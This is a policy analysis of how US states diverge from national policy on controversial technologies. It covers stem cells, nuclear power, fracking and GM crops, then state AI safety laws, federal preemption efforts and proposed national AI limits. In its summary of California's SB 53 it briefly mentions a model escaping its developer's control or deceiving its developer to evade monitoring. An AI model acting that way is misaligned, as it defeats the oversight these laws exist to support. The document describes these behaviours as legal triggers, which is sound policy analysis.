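Whether a restriction holds depends on each state's share of the restricted activity, and population is only a rough guide to that. *Governing controversial science* (2017) counted the stem cell papers in the leading journals *Science* and *Nature* from 1998 to 2008. California, Maryland and New York, all of which funded the research, produced 51 percent of the American papers in each journal. The papers cover all types of stem cell, not only embryonic ones. Still, states that already did about half of the country's best-known work in the field were paying to continue it.

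Many strict laws look less impressive by the same test. Vermont had no fracking when it banned the practice in 2012. When the seven states banned cultivated meat, hardly anybody was selling it. New York did give up something, since part of the state lies over the gas-rich Marcellus Shale, but drilling continued across the border in Pennsylvania.

### How many states ban embryo research?

Even one entry in the table can depend on how a researcher reads the law. Published counts of the states that ban embryo research range from five to 11.

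Pew's six states are Michigan, Louisiana, Indiana, Arkansas, North Dakota and South Dakota. It describes their laws as bans on cloning for research or therapy, which is narrower than a ban on all embryonic stem cell research. Acosta and Golub put Indiana and Arkansas in a separate group, where scientists may not clone embryos but can probably do other embryonic stem cell research.

Acosta and Golub list Louisiana, South Dakota, North Dakota, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a stem cell scientist could face criminal penalties. South Dakota clearly belongs on the list, because its law forbids research that destroys a human embryo, and a scientist who breaks it risks a year in prison. Ohio is doubtful, because the clause they quote covers only the product of a conception "which is aborted", and a surplus embryo from a fertility clinic has never been in a womb. Oklahoma's clause is also about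 abortion.

The Catholic bishops' conference, which opposes research that destroys human embryos, lists nine states where such research appears to be illegal regardless of who funds it (USCCB's *Current State Laws Against Human Embryo Research*). The highest count is in Matthews and Moralí's *Can We Do That Here?*, which found 29 states with laws that affect research on human embryos, including 11 that ban it.

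Specialists can disagree even about one statute. Acosta and Golub list Arizona as limiting only the use of public funds for cloning, whereas The New Atlantis (2015) describes all forms of human cloning as illegal there since 2010.

The count of looser states in this row is just as uncertain. It rises from seven to ten if confirming that the research is legal counts as loosening. It falls to five if a state must spend most of its grants on embryonic cells to qualify, since New York and New Jersey did not, according to Georgia Tech. Depending on the definitions, the result lies anywhere between 10–5 for the looser states and 11–5 for the stricter ones.

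Several of the bans predate President Bush's funding limit. Michigan's date from 1978 and 1998, and Louisiana's law on embryos in fertility clinics dates from 1986, 12 years before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Legislators wrote many of these laws to address abortion or fertility treatment, and restricted stem cell research by accident. Bloomberg Law's *State 'Personhood' Laws Threaten Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2022) warned that laws giving embryos the rights of people, which states passed mainly to restrict abortion, could also put this research at risk.

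Two states lifted their bans on the research while the Bush limit lasted, though neither offered any money for it. Iowa's legislature repealed its 2002 ban in 2007, and Michigan's voters overturned theirs in November 2008 by 53 percent to 47.

### Nuclear power and the decline of the strict states

Nuclear power shows that a single date can be misleading. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted new plants since the 1970s. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), Rhode Island was among the first, in 1974, and the laws take different forms. Some ban construction, some require a vote by the legislature or the public, and some forbid new plants until the federal government opens a permanent storage site for nuclear waste. Because the government has never opened one, the last kind has become a lasting ban.

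The states were able to do this despite federal control of nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because its purpose was economic. Only the federal government could decide whether a reactor was safe, but a state could decline to pay for one while the cost of handling the waste was unknown. A state can therefore sometimes restrict a technology for one reason even when federal law bars it from doing so for another.

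Eight of the 16 states still have a statewide nuclear moratorium, while Connecticut and New York keep partial ones. The other six have repealed theirs: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. About twice as many states were strict in 2000, and very few may be by 2035.

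New Jersey changed fastest. Its old law required a method of waste disposal approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a condition the state now calls impossible to meet. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the repeal in April 2026, and by July she had signed a second law that sets up a competition to supply at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power, about the output of one large reactor (World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026)).

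Repealing a ban does not by itself get a reactor built. Kentucky lifted its ban in 2017, but *State Nuclear Policies* (2025), a survey from the federal nuclear research programme GAIN, records several years in which the state's legislature took no further action on nuclear power. Kentucky had no nuclear plant in the spring of 2026. *New England not likely to see nuclear power revival any time soon* (Moritz, 2026) found that many leaders in that region were looking to nuclear power despite the obstacles.

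### Crops in Europe and Australia, and a reactor in Bavaria

European Union institutions approve genetically modified crops for the whole territory. Until 2015, a country that objected had to produce evidence of a danger to health or the environment. A directive that year let governments refuse cultivation of an approved crop for other reasons, such as land use or the effect on farmers' incomes. A government first asked the company to leave its territory out of the approval, and could impose a ban if the company refused.

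By the deadline in October 2015, 17 of the 28 EU member countries had opted out for their whole territory, as had four regions: Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Together they held about 65 percent of the EU's population. Only one genetically modified crop was on sale to farmers at the time, an insect-resistant maize, and its maker, Monsanto, did not contest the requests. Spain, which grew most of the EU's crop, did not opt out. The countries and regions that did therefore gave up little, as Vermont did when it banned fracking.

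Australia's national regulator approved genetically modified canola in 2003. Five of the six states then banned commercial planting. National law let them do so only to protect their markets, for example if foreign buyers would pay more for conventional grain. It reserved safety decisions for the national regulator, much as American law does with nuclear power. Victoria and New South Wales allowed planting in 2008, and Western Australia did in 2010. South Australia followed in 2020, except on Kangaroo Island. Only Tasmania still has a statewide ban, which runs to 2029.

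These strict states behaved as the strict American states did on nuclear power. They justified their laws on economic grounds, and most of the laws ended within 20 years, once farmers could see neighbours across the border growing the crop without losing customers.

The one foreign attempt to loosen failed immediately. Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, including Isar 2 in Bavaria. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, asked the national government to change the law so that the state could keep Isar 2 running on its own responsibility. The national environment minister refused. Germany's constitution reserves nuclear law for the national parliament, so Bavaria could not act alone, and the reactor stayed shut.

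In most of these foreign cases, the higher level of government has a permissive policy, so the lower levels also mostly tighten it. The cases are evidence that the baseline problem isn't unique to America, but they can't be used to determine whether states tend to loosen or tighten.

### Four explanations

Most states do not depart from national policy. *The origins of human embryonic stem cell research policies* (2013) examined what distinguished the states that supported or restricted the research. Party politics, a state's existing laws on moral questions, the strength of its scientists and the policies of its neighbours all mattered. Each of the usual theories of federalism covers one or two of these factors.

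The best-known theory is the race to the bottom, in which states relax their rules to attract business until none has strict rules left. It fits some of the evidence. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* surveyed stem cell scientists and found that they strongly preferred permissive states and were more likely to move if they worked in a restrictive one. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) also found that permissive policies strongly predicted where scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. Both surveys measured preferences rather than actual moves, but legislators acted as if they believed the findings. The nuclear repeals fit the theory too.

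Cultivated meat doesn't fit the pattern. Seven states turned the industry away, and several of them raise many cattle. Competition between states favours the businesses a state already has or hopes to attract, and established businesses often want protection from new ones.

California's rules for its stem cell grants were stricter than what came before, because the federal government had written almost no rules for work it did not fund. In one clear case, though, competition between states put downward pressure on ethical standards. New York became the first state to let researchers use public money to pay women for donating eggs, which California forbade. California's legislature voted in 2013 to allow payment too, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed the bill.

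A large market can also pull standards up, which the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect. Federal law forbids states to write their own emission rules for new cars, except California, which may do so with a federal waiver. Other states may adopt California's rules, and by 2023, 17 states had adopted at least some of them. Carmakers therefore never face more than two standards, and building every car to the stricter one can be cheaper than running two production lines.

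Car emissions are the only case in the table where this plainly happened. The effect depends on companies selling a product across state lines, so it doesn't reach work that stays in one place. New York's fracking ban, for example, did not make wells in Pennsylvania any cleaner. California also needs federal permission to set its own car emissions rules, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the waivers for its newest ones.

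The most flattering theory is that states are laboratories. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one state could try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, doubt that states experiment nearly as often as judges assume. A politician can lose the next election over a failed experiment, while a state that waits can copy a successful one without taking that risk. The table supports their doubt to the extent that most states did nothing about most of the technologies.

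When states copied each other, they rarely waited for results. Connecticut created its stem cell programme in 2005 and Maryland created one in 2006, both with outside scientists judging the proposals, as in California. But CIRM made its first grants only in April 2006, so neither state could have known whether the Californian design worked. Alabama banned cultivated meat six days after Florida did. By contrast, legislators considering cannabis in the 2010s and 2020s could look at years of sales in Colorado.

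Campaigners explain this speed better than experiments do. Acosta and Golub trace Proposition 71 to a group of Hollywood parents of diabetic children, who first organised to stop a bill in Congress that would have made cloning for research a crime. Once it was clear that Washington would not loosen its policy under President Bush, they took their money and pollsters to California. On the other side, New Jersey Right to Life and donors to Americans for Prosperity, a national group linked to the industrialists Charles and David Koch, paid for the campaign that defeated New Jersey's bond in 2007. The Center for Genetics and Society's *State laws bypass research ban* (2006) described statehouses as a "relief valve" for supporters of the research, and noted that opponents were having some success there too.

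### Do states act to oppose Washington?

The last theory is the partisan one, that states run by one party resist a national government run by the other, whatever the subject. If so, resistance should fade when the presidency passes to the other party.

The stem cell cases partly support a partisan explanation. Democrats controlled the legislatures of the supportive states that Acosta and Golub examined, while a Republican was president. But they found that all of those states except New Jersey had Republican governors, whose enthusiasm varied a good deal. Jodi Rell of Connecticut was an advocate, while Mitt Romney of Massachusetts vetoed his state's stem cell bill.

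Voters were less partisan than legislators. Orange County, California, backed Bush over Kerry by 60 percent to 39 in 2004 and approved Proposition 71 the same day with 52 percent. In Missouri two years later, the candidates in a close Senate race took opposite sides on a measure to protect stem cell research, and it passed by only about 50,000 votes out of 2.1 million. Some commentators thought the measure lost votes because it had become linked to the parties.

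Cultivated meat is a clearer test. Florida and Alabama passed their bans under President Biden, whose regulators had approved the product. The other five states, all with Republican legislatures, passed theirs in the months after Trump took office in January 2025, which suggests that opposition to a Democratic administration was not the motive.

Nuclear power offers similar evidence from a technology the national government favours. The Trump administration supports new reactors, yet *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) reported that officials in Democratic states were embracing them as electricity demand rose and federal money for renewable energy dried up. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reported that Sherrill, a Democrat, had campaigned on new nuclear plants. In New York, Governor Kathy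 Hochul raised the state's nuclear target from one gigawatt to five, while another Democrat, State Senator Kevin Parker, planned a bill for a two-year moratorium (Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*).

Party therefore seems to matter mostly through what each party's voters want on the subject, and much less through a wish to defy the president. Democratic states loosened cannabis rules and tightened fracking rules under presidents of both parties. So a friendly president will not bring a reluctant state into line with a national restriction if the state's voters or industries want the technology.

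### Was the patchwork a failure?

Mintrom argued that competition between states had been a poor way to handle stem cell research. He thought contradictions in the Bush administration's conservatism had encouraged states to compete, and that the resulting patchwork of funding and rules had "not been ideal from several perspectives".

The complaints came mostly from people who wanted more research. Daniel Perry of the Alliance for Aging Research told Pew that building small copies of NIH in the states was "at best, a temporary solution". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that states lacked the infrastructure and resources to drive biomedical research, and pointed to Missouri, where repeated attempts to undo the 2006 vote were putting off investors and scientists. Rice University's *Embryo and embryoid research state regulations are morally inconsistent* summarizes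 a paper by Matthews and Moralí, who found that one state can publicly fund research that another bans and called the state-by-state approach "arguably inefficient".

There is a reasonable case for the patchwork. *Governing controversial science*, which Mintrom co-wrote, praised California's part in it. The state's stem cell agency held eight public meetings on its ethical rules, changed the drafts in response to comments, and kept the rules flexible enough for scientists to work with colleagues in other states. Americans were lead authors of 65 percent of the stem cell papers in *Science* and 72 percent of those in *Nature* between 1998 and 2008. These totals include uncontroversial stem cells and would hide the early drop in embryonic work that Furman and colleagues found, but they do not suggest that the field collapsed. After New Jersey's voters refused the bond in 2007, Bioethics Today's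 *Stem cell federalism flunks in New Jersey not* pointed out that one state's refusal had little effect on total funding, since California and others were still spending. A single national programme would have had no other funders to fall back on.

Which side is right depends on what would have replaced the patchwork. Compared with a national programme that paid for work on new cell lines, the patchwork was slow and wasteful, because scientists built second laboratories and each state wrote its own rules. But Congress could not pass such a programme over President Bush's veto. The House of Representatives had approved a national ban on cloning that covered research, and only the Senate stopped it. If the realistic alternative was a ban like that, scientists were better off with the patchwork.

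Opponents of the research could make the same comparison in reverse. They got the laws they wanted in a handful of states, where few scientists were doing the work anyway. A scientist could go to prison in South Dakota for deriving a cell line that California would pay for.

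## What states have done about AI so far

The US government has no general law restricting how companies develop or use AI, and the Trump administration promotes both. A state can therefore be stricter than national policy but can hardly be more permissive, as with cultivated meat and fracking. A few states have written safety rules for the most powerful models, and many have passed laws on particular uses of AI. Most states give tax breaks to the data centres that AI runs on.

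### Safety laws for the largest developers

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. The text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

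These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and report to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use internally.

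Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. But if a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, that can count as an incident before anyone is hurt.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't ban any model or require permission to train or release one. Because each company sets its own risk thresholds, a company could comply with a weak plan.

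New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) describes the result as closely tracking California's law. The amended act drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the fines to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

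New York's RAISE Act covers frontier AI models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Californian company cannot avoid it by having no office there (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without another vote in the legislature. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

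Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An outside auditor could find that a company had not followed its own safety plan. In California, officials would have to learn of such a failure from the company or a whistleblower.

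By the same count as the earlier table of ten technologies, three states, or 6 percent, have passed frontier laws. Those states have 22 percent of the population. But California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so its law applies where much of the work takes place. The frontier laws restrain AI development less than a ban would, but they reach nearly all of it, whereas Vermont banned fracking in a state that has none.

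All three are milder than what some of their sponsors wanted. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. California then passed a law based on disclosure, and New York rewrote its own law to match California's.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law dealt with ordinary uses of AI, in response to the worry that software used to screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers might discriminate. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) lists the duties it would have placed on employers, including risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews. Legislators had already postponed the law from February to June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April.

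The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention against a state's AI regulation. The department argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. It could not easily argue preemption, since there was no federal AI law to displace Colorado's.

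No judge ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause the law while legislators rewrote it, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced a replacement on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

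The new act applies to technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public services. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

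A state working group had published a narrower framework on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, and the votes in May were nearly unanimous, so the lawsuit probably sped up the retreat rather than caused it. The lawsuit may resume, because the judge's order gives xAI 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules, including any under a replacement law, to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government reported that alleged violations will be safe from penalties until two weeks after the court decides that request.

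Businesses still object to the replacement. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in October, argued that companies needed at least a year to comply after Colorado published the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw pointed out does not bind future enforcement. Attorney General Weiser leaves office in January. Cannabis sellers relied on a similar assurance from the Justice Department until 2018.

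In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a new federal proposal aimed at state AI laws. The proposal singled out a Colorado law that the state had repealed two months earlier.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

A narrower state law has done better in court so far. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn a picture of a person into a realistic nude image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI sued five days before that date, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment by restricting speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

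On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was xAI's delay of almost three months after the law was signed. The judge also found no irreparable harm to the company and thought the public interest favoured the state. xAI has appealed. Because the judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, the ruling is weak evidence about how other state AI laws will fare.

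### Bills, laws and data-centre moratoria

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures reported that summer that 38 states had adopted about 100 measures that year, so roughly one bill in ten succeeded. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, had counted about 1,500 more bills by the spring of 2026. Many of the laws deal with deepfakes, chatbots or state agencies' own software, so these totals are a poor measure of how many states restrict the development of AI.

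Some limits on AI come from opposition to data centres, which are noisy and use a lot of electricity, land and sometimes water. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year after residents opposed a large project. Counties in Georgia and Indiana have also imposed pauses. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators declined to exempt a project at a former paper mill.

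A local pause on data centre construction more often moves a project to the next county than stops it. These pauses still matter to anyone considering a national limit, because a local government that can't regulate an AI model can refuse permission for the building that would house it. Residents who worry about their electricity bills might also support a limit on data centres without having any view on AI safety.

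### Tax breaks, public computers and looser rules

Many of the same states pay to attract data centres. About three dozen states exempt them from sales tax on equipment, which can be worth a lot because owners replace expensive chips every few years. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue. Texas had expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but raised the estimate to $1 billion within two years.

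Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up about $1.6 billion in revenue through tax exemptions for them in the 2025 fiscal year. Its legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, most of them from construction. Most states set no annual limit on these exemptions, so the cost grows with the industry and legislators do not vote on it each year. At its 2025 rate, Virginia would forgo more in two years than the $3 billion that California's voters approved for stem cells.

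States have put much less into computers of their own. New York's Empire AI, which began in 2024, gives universities and research institutes shared computing power that none could easily afford alone. The state and private donors have committed more than $500 million over about ten years. Its first machine, Alpha, began running at the University at Buffalo in late 2024, and Governor Hochul announced a larger one, Beta, in 2025.

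California has done less. SB 53 sets up a group of 14 people to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group must report on the cluster's cost, management and possible funding by 1 January 2027, and then dissolves. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Other states have moved to limit their own rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, lets state and local governments restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources only when doing so is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar laws. The act binds state and local governments, so it gives nobody in Montana a defence against a federal restriction.

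Regulatory sandboxes let companies test products under relaxed rules while officials monitor them. Utah opened one for AI in 2024, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 created one that allows testing for up to 36 months. That month, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew certain routine prescriptions, which state rules normally reserve for licensed people. These sandboxes waive only state rules.

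### Why these programmes are not counter-funding

These subsidies have no national restriction to offset. National policy on AI favours more data centres and faster development, so Virginia's tax break and Texas's nuclear fund support federal goals.

Empire AI comes closest to a state funding what the national government restricts, since federal programmes have given academic scientists only a small fraction of the computing power that companies have. But that shortage comes mainly from the price of chips, and no federal rule withholds money from academic AI research. The main federal restrictions on AI hardware are export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and no state is paying for a way around them.

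If Congress limited AI, the same programmes could become counter-funding without any changes. A tax exemption already in state law would subsidise whatever data centres were still legal, and New York would have a working public computer and an organisation to run it. California had nothing comparable for stem cells in 2001.

### Washington's attempts to stop stricter states

While states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to block them. Their first serious attempt was a provision in the budget bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban and then turned against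 it. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Several senators had supported a ban until the compromise collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor, voted to remove it. Supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also aimed to keep states with such laws from getting any of the roughly $20 billion in broadband money left over after networks were built. A president can't displace state law by executive order, so this one relies on lawsuits and states' fear of losing grants. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these federal moves, according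 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

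A document from Trahan's office said that the draft would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of the state's watermark law. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the national standards. The line between development and use could be hard to draw. Colorado, for instance, requires developers to give their customers documents about a system's training data and limitations, and a court would have to decide whether that regulates development.

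Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered national rules in return. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish risk plans much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), large developers would also face audits twice a year, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

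In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but its own bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They objected that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

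| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill | States could not enforce most of them for ten years | Senate removed the ban in July, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None directly; federal lawsuits and pressure through grants | Justice Department backed challenges in Colorado and Minnesota |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Displaces laws on developing models for three years | Not law by the November elections |
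| October 2026 | Anthropic's bill | Overrides some of them | Anthropic promised new wording |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the election could bring a federal standard. A federal ban on state AI laws that offers nothing in return now looks unlikely, since most Democrats opposed even a draft that one of their own had co-written. President Trump can still veto a standard that leaves strict state laws in place, so both sides would have to compromise, as the sponsors of the June draft did.

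### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a single national rule mostly cite cost and competition with other countries. Obernolte said that a clear federal framework would promote innovation and keep the United States ahead in AI. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department argued that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers. Trahan's office instead argued that audits and whistleblower protections "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

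The burden of conflicting rules is easiest to see in automated decisions. California's privacy regulations on these decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. Suppose a lender's software scores each applicant, and an employee who understands the scores reviews the file and can overrule them. Colorado's act would apply if the score affected the outcome, but California's rules would not apply, because the software has not replaced the human decision. Colorado's act also covers small companies and nonprofit organisations that California's rules leave out.

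The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models. New York copied much of California's SB 53, so a company can probably satisfy most of both laws with a single safety plan. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

Supporters of state laws doubt that Congress will act in time. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor on AI regulation into "a federal ceiling". He called state legislators a backstop for holding technology companies to account while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least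 as much as it preempts".

By Steinhauser's test, the June draft does fairly well on frontier safety. A company that broke the rules for a month could owe about $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Audits would be twice as frequent as in Illinois. The draft does worse on unforeseen problems. If a new danger in how companies train models were discovered in 2027, no state could write its own rule for it until the three years ended, and Congress has not yet passed a general AI law.

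## Estimating whether a national limit on AI would hold

National rules for the most capable AI models were still voluntary in early December 2026, so states had nothing to defy. President Trump signed an executive order in June for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported, and AI chief executives have since signed a White House accord on superintelligence. But several proposals would bind companies. Whether such a restriction would hold against a determined state depends, as before, on its type, the state's legal powers and budget, and whether federal officers could enforce the restriction without state police.

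### The limits people have proposed

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 a day later. They asked the US government to support international work on rules and technical methods that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet, so the letter proposes no restriction. The tools it requests would still matter to every other proposal, because a government can't enforce a limit on training without knowing who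 is training what.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then went further. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators, and wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The fifth part would provide a way to pace the whole frontier. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

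Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes the power this would give a regulator. The duty to assess risks would begin when a developer starts training a model or using it internally, long before any customer sees it. An agency could block a training run as well as a release, whereas Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for power to block or deter deployment. Amodei now prefers to stop models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, rather than cap the computing power that companies spend on research. The combination is a licensing rule, which Parekh calls close to a licence to train.

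The waiting period before a new model is used in research shows how hard it is for one company to restrain itself. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a developer finished a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of research for three-quarters of the time until the next one arrived, and a 14-day wait for less than an eighth. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

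Most proposals in Congress are also licensing rules in the broad sense, since they allow an activity only under set conditions. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want companies to build in a "kill switch" that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

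Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published the FRONTIER Act in July, after their June draft. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe were imminent. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

One of two proposed prohibitions, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban developing any system that matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Work on advanced AI would also stop until a new federal agency had rules in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Bernie Sanders, announced the bill as "forthcoming legislation"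 on 3 September.

The other prohibition is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from March 2026. According to the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured, among other things, that AI was safe and did not raise electricity prices, and that workers shared its economic gains. Nobody could say in advance when those conditions would be met, so the moratorium could become permanent.

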